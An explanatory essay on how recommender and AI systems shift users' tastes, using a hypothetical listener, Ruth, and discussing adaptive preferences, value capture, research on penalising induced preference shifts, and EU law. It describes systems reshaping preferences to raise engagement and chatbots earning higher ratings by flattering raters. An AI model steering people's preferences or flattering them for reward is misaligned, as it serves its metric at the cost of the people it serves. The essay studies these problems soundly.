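A music service can satisfy a listener by finding music she likes, or by changing her taste to match the music it has. She might say she was satisfied either way. If the service has changed her taste, her satisfaction alone can't show that the change was good for her, because she is judging by her new taste.

The usual defence of recommender systems is that they infer what users prefer and supply it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this defence equates being well off with getting what one prefers, and that research on these systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

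Some cases are hard to judge. Suppose that in January, Ruth plays in a band, goes to concerts with friends, and likes songs partly because someone meant them. Over the year, a service learns what keeps her listening and generates slow choral music for her that never ends or repeats. By December she listens for five hours a day, has left the band and rarely plays anything made by a person. She is healthy, does her job well and has never enjoyed music more. Nobody lied to her about where the music came from. But if she had foreseen this in January, she would have been appalled.

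### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it to explain adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit the options they have. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his new preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

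Some viewers of Chinese short dramas may be in the position of the fox with the sour grapes. Producers now make almost no new live-action fantasy series, so a fan who says she prefers AI drama may prefer it only because there is little else to watch. Someone could find out by offering her a good new live-action series and seeing whether she still prefers the AI ones.

Adapting isn't always a mistake, though. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has also adjusted to her options, and few people would say her love of conducting isn't real. It seems to matter whether she approves of the new preference when she knows how it formed.

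Ruth's case differs from the fox's because nobody took her options away. She could rejoin the band tomorrow, but the generated music is easier to get and she enjoys it more.

### Five possible judges

Each test in the table starts from a general premise about when a change is harmful. Adding a fact about Ruth gives a verdict.

| Who judges | A change is harmful if... | Verdict on Ruth |
|---|---|---|
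| Her earlier self | the person before the change would have rejected it | Harmful |
| Her later self | the person after the change regrets it | Not harmful |
| An informed self | she would reject it after careful thought about all the facts | Unclear |
| The self she would have become without the system | that person would reject it | Probably harmful |
| Competent judges | people who know both ways of listening prefer the old one | Depends on the judges |

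The wishes of Ruth's earlier self matter because people make plans for their own lives, and a service that overrides her plans shows her little respect. But if every change her earlier self would have objected to were a harm, a lot of ordinary growth would count as harm. Many fourteen-year-olds would be appalled to learn that they will one day enjoy opera. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows another problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. The verdict also depends on which earlier self is used. If Ruth joined a new service in December, her "earlier self" would be the one who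 loves endless choral music, and the new service would have to keep her that way.

Her later self has the advantage of knowing what the new life is like. However, a system can produce the approval that this test relies on. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one turns him into a believer who wants more. The first recommendation scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. If the system adds up these scores, the total is positive by the third recommendation. Any sufficiently thorough change would pass this test. Regret is more informative than approval, because a person who regrets a change has reached that view despite the system's influence.

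Asking what Ruth would want if she were fully informed avoids some of these problems. She may not know that the service selects music to increase listening time, or that she now sees her friends half as often. If she would change her habits on learning this, her present contentment rests partly on ignorance. But she would still weigh the facts by her present values, so January Ruth and December Ruth could both learn everything, think it over for a week and still disagree. Some facts are also hard to learn without changing. To know what it is like to love this music, January Ruth would have to listen to it for months, which might change what she values.

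The fourth test compares Ruth with the person she would have become if the service hadn't existed. It allows for ordinary growth, which the first test doesn't. But tastes formed without the service aren't necessarily better. She might have spent the year listening to a radio station that played the same forty songs. The test would also count against a good teacher who introduced her to music she would never have found alone, if the person she would have become without the teacher would have disliked it.

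John Stuart Mill proposed the last test in *Utilitarianism* in the 1860s. He argued that one pleasure is better than another if nearly everyone who knows both well, and can appreciate both, clearly prefers it. For Ruth, the judges would be people who have spent months listening to both generated music and a wide range of human-made music. Their preference would be better evidence than a first impression. But it may be impossible to find judges who are equally able to enjoy both. Years of playing in bands could make someone better at hearing what a band does and less able to become absorbed in music that doesn't develop. Even if most of the judges preferred the band, Ruth might be an exception.

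The tests are most useful when they agree. If Ruth would have rejected the change in January, regrets it in December, and would have felt the same both times with more information, it is hard to see what could justify the change. The case is harder when the tests disagree, because the verdict then depends on whether her earlier or later self has more authority.

### Hasn't taste always come from somewhere?

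Ruth's January taste also came from other people. Her parents played certain records, her school taught certain composers, and critics and radio stations decided which new bands she would hear about. Arielli (2018), in *Taste and the algorithm*, points out that people have always looked to critics and other tastemakers, and that choices about art also express identity and status. Recommender systems can help people understand and refine their taste, as well as shape it. Outside influence alone doesn't make a taste suspect, because all tastes are influenced from outside.

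Ranking tastes can also be snobbery. Respectable people once dismissed novels and jazz. A critic who pities Ruth for her choral music may just be defending the status of people who know about bands. She is happy and harming nobody, so it seems fair to ask the critic what Ruth has lost.

One answer is that the service has different aims from a parent or a critic. Arielli distinguishes between helping users find what they want and getting them to keep looking. The two often coincide, but when they don't, a service that earns money from listening time has a reason to keep users looking. This can't be the whole answer, because commercial radio stations also tried to keep people listening. But a radio station couldn't compose a new song for Ruth whenever her attention wandered. She can also argue with a critic's reasons, while a feed usually plays the next track without giving any.

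Some people would call what happened to Ruth manipulation, but Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that the word often fits badly, because the usual accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude. An algorithm that learned to play choral music because it raised listening time needn't have had any intention or attitude towards Ruth, and the engineers may never have heard of her. If she was harmed, the harm may lie in what happened to her rather than in what anyone intended.

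### When a number takes over

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a harm that can occur even when a person agrees to it. Nguyen tells of a couple on a long holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it didn't involve enough steps. They had probably never decided that step counts mattered more than art or friendship, but their fitness trackers gave them a clear number for steps, which they didn't have for friendship.

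Value capture happens when a person with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life. Someone who follows a step count for three months, asks whether she feels better and then drops it hasn't been captured, because she used the number as a tool and stayed in charge of her own values. Someone who takes a value from her family or religion and adjusts it to suit herself hasn't been captured either.

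By this definition, Ruth's absorption in choral music isn't value capture, because no simplified statement of what music is for has replaced her own. It would be closer to value capture if she kept listening to protect a 200-day streak. A songwriter who still says she wants to move people, but judges each song by its streams, fits the definition better. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number replaces how she applies her value, not how she describes it.

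The producers of formulaic short dramas may not be captured. Nguyen distinguishes law school administrators, who had to chase rankings regardless of what they valued, from applicants, who came to care about the rankings themselves. A producer who thinks the formula is silly but needs the clicks is like the administrators.

Nguyen argues that groups can be captured too. A company might start out wanting to help people discover music, choose listening time as a rough measure of success, and a few years later discuss only listening time. This could happen without bad intentions, and it would affect millions of listeners whose own values were still intact.

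One objection is that simple measures are useful. They motivate people and let strangers agree on what counts as success, and many users buy a fitness tracker because they want the push. Nguyen accepts that these benefits sometimes outweigh the drawback. The drawback is that a person who adopts such a measure stops fitting her values to her own circumstances, because an institution chose the measure for being easy to count.

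### Captivation and company

Aesthetic autonomy is, roughly, a person's ability to choose and judge works for herself. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism*, the philosopher Anthony Cross argues that relying too much on recommendations can reduce this autonomy, as well as how much people explore and the satisfaction they get from art. The most popular systems aim to captivate people by offering content, and ways of engaging with it, that are attractive and effortless at first but gradually reshape people's tastes so that they depend on the platform. Brown (2025) makes a related argument in *Recommended Selves* that recommendations affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves.

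Ruth could object that she chose the choral music herself and would choose it again. Liking something, even something she thinks is bad, isn't a failure of self-control. IAI's *The world as will and streams* makes this point about people who love *Twilight*, then describes aesthetic weakness of will as basically Netflix's business model. Ruth would show this weakness if she thought every evening that she should stop and go to rehearsal, but stayed for another hour. She would then be failing by her own standards. The chatbot users who came to want more while liking it less may have been in a similar position. But in the hard case, Ruth has no such conflict.

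Ruth's clearest loss may be the company of other listeners. Nobody else has heard her music, so she can't recommend a piece to a friend, argue about it or sing it with anyone. Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, argues that many of the richest goods in people's aesthetic lives consist in doing something together, such as playing in a band. *Disoriented and alone in the "experience machine"* (2021) raises a similar worry that Netflix's personalisation can make it harder for people to share films and series with one another.

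This argument doesn't require anyone to rank choral music below rock, but it can't settle the case, because some people are content to enjoy things alone. If Ruth still cares about playing with others and has just stopped doing it, she has lost something by her own standards. If she no longer cares, we still have to decide whether the earlier or the later Ruth should judge the change.

### Putting a number on the shift

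A company has to choose which algorithm to release, even if philosophers can leave that question open. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate, before anyone uses an algorithm, how it would change people's tastes.

The researchers first train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they picked. The records don't contain tastes, so the network infers them from these choices, on the assumption that people are more likely to pick items that match their taste. It also learns how tastes tend to change. They can then simulate a new algorithm. In each round, the network estimates a user's taste, the algorithm offers a list, and the network predicts the user's choice, which is added to the history for the next round.

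Next, they compare the predicted tastes with "safe shifts", which are changes they are fairly willing to trust. One safe shift is no change at all, which corresponds to the earlier self. The other is how tastes would move if users received random items, which stands in for life without the system. For each one, they calculate

excess shift = sum over time of (the chosen item's score by the new taste − its score by the safe taste)

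Suppose a choral track scores 9 by Ruth's new taste, 2 by her January taste and 4 by the taste she would have after a year of random music. It adds 7 to the first measure of excess shift and 5 to the second.

Finally, they train the algorithm to maximise the sum of all three scores instead of only the first. The choral track then gets 9 + 2 + 4 = 15. A folk song that scores 6, 7 and 6 gets 19, so the algorithm ranks it higher, although Ruth would currently enjoy it less.

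The researchers tested this on simulated users over ten rounds. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which meant an algorithm could gain engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The simulated users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, much like Elster's fox. In the table, "short-sighted" algorithms accounted for only the next choice, while "long-term" ones accounted for the whole run.

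| Algorithm | Score by current taste | Score by original taste | Score by random-feed taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The long-term algorithm got the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-term algorithm. The researchers call that loss slight, though few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted algorithm.

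A real company couldn't see people's true tastes, so the researchers also trained algorithms using only the network's estimates. The penalty still raised the true total, from 3.4 to 15.5. The network's estimates ranked the two algorithms correctly, but they put the total for the algorithm without a penalty at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. A company that relied on such estimates might therefore release an algorithm that shifts tastes much more than the company expects.

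No real users took part, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to them. The random feed is also an odd stand-in for natural changes in taste, because it depends on what is in the catalogue. A random selection of Deezer's new releases, for example, would give Ruth far more AI music than its own recommendations do, so the method would treat a drift towards AI music as natural. It would also penalise an algorithm for gradually leading disco fans to love hip-hop.

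### When no test wins

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a better rule would avoid such problems. In their model, a person's state of mind determines how she scores everything the AI does, and the AI's actions can change that state of mind. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting scores best under every state of mind she could reach. Ruth's situation is normatively ambiguous because January Ruth and December Ruth would choose different feeds.

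They compared eight rules for what an AI system should maximise, including versions of the earlier-self, later-self and no-system tests. Every rule could either reward influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be of much use. They also suggest that ordinary preference tuning resembles the later-self test. Raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them or sounding authoritative. Optimising only for the next click doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait gets that click and disappoints people later.

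Their most cautious rule allows a system to act only in ways that every possible self would rate at least as highly as having no system. Among the options that pass, it picks one that no other option beats for one self without being worse for another. With some invented ratings, it would work like this for Ruth:

| Option | January Ruth's rating | December Ruth's rating | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
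| No recommendations | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Endless choral music | 2 | 9 | No |
| Only bands she knew in January | 8 | 4 | No |
| Mostly human-made music, with some generated choral pieces | 6 | 7 | Yes |

The rule picks the mixed feed. But if December Ruth rated the mixed feed at 4, the rule would allow only no recommendations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations their rule would permit only doing nothing, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

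Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that this is too restrictive, because AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their developers do. They propose to limit the influence instead. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and suggest five constraints:

- The system shouldn't set these layers against one another, for example by feeding a want that undermines a value.
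- The person should still endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The system should stay within a limit on how far, and how fast, it moves her preferences compared with some baseline.
- It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Ruth's service would meet the second constraint, since she is glad of the change. It might fail the first if she still valued playing with other people. The third would depend on the limit and the baseline, both of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. Their paper is a mathematical sketch without experiments. Their approach is useful because it requires designers to state which changes they consider acceptable, but designers still have to decide which ones are.

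### Letting users turn it down

In late 2025, Pinterest and TikTok announced settings that let users see less AI-generated content, and Deezer now lets listeners filter out AI music. These controls avoid most of the philosophical difficulty because they leave the decision to the user. But they can only act on content that the platform recognises as AI-generated. The illustrator who blocked AI images on her phone found that the algorithm still sent her more whenever she looked at something related.

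People can also reverse a setting once their tastes have changed. Ruth might have switched AI music off in January, but by December she would switch it back on. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget this and order fast food. A platform could let people choose a delay, so that a limit Ruth set in January would take a week to remove. This would give her earlier preferences some weight without making them permanent.

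Defaults probably matter more than settings that people have to find. The guarded maths tutors, for example, protected students' learning because they withheld answers from everyone who used them. But hiding AI music by default would also mean choosing for people who enjoy it.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. They don't have to make that version the default.

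The experiments on real platforms suggest that such an option would have limited effects. Chronological feeds barely changed people's politics on Facebook and Instagram. On X, switching to one didn't undo the ranked feed's influence, probably because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. Turning off profiling may therefore do more for new users than for people like December Ruth.

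The effect of removing a profile also depends on what replaces it. In Spotify's podcast experiment, recommending popular podcasts led to more varied listening than personalisation did, but researchers estimated that recommending popular titles would make Netflix viewing less diverse. A feed without profiling could broaden Ruth's taste or just show her the same hits as everyone else.

The EU's AI Act includes disclosure rules for generated content that are due to apply from August 2026. Under these rules, companies that provide generators must mark their output as AI-made in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of existing people, places or events, must also disclose that the content is artificial. An AI song by an invented singer may not count as a deepfake, so a listener may see no label unless the streaming service detects the mark and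 displays one.

Labels would help with the informed-self test, and they slightly lower how much people like a work, but they may not protect people from influence. In the experiments on AI writing suggestions, telling people that the suggestions were slanted didn't reduce the effect on their attitudes. Ruth wouldn't learn anything new from a label, because she has always known that her music is AI-made.

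The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slow change of taste that the person welcomes would be very hard to fit into that ban, because people disagree about whether it is a harm. Will Mbioh criticises the assumption behind these European laws and their British counterparts that each individual has agency on her own. He argues that on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, agency arises from the interaction between users and algorithms. If he is right, a law that gives Ruth information and a choice may come too late, because the system has already helped to shape the person who chooses.

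### Curating for the public

Public broadcasters such as the BBC try to cover many genres, serve minorities as well as majorities, and give people some experiences in common. A streaming service could do something similar by reserving a few places in everyone's list for the same varied set of new music. Ruth would then hear some songs that her friends had also heard. People's listening would become slightly more alike, which in this case is part of the purpose.

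*Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms* (Krook, 2025) suggests designing for chance discoveries like those of the early internet. This idea has a little support from simulations in which some noise improved listeners' long-term enjoyment. Designing for chance also requires less agreement about what is good than a list chosen by experts does.

Someone still has to choose the shared songs, and human curators can be as narrow as algorithms. Radio, for example, was slow to accept hip-hop. A service could reduce this risk by rotating its editors, publishing the reasons for their choices and asking listeners months later which songs they were glad to have discovered. Nobody seems to have tested whether shared lists, AI filters or feeds without profiling change what people like over several years.
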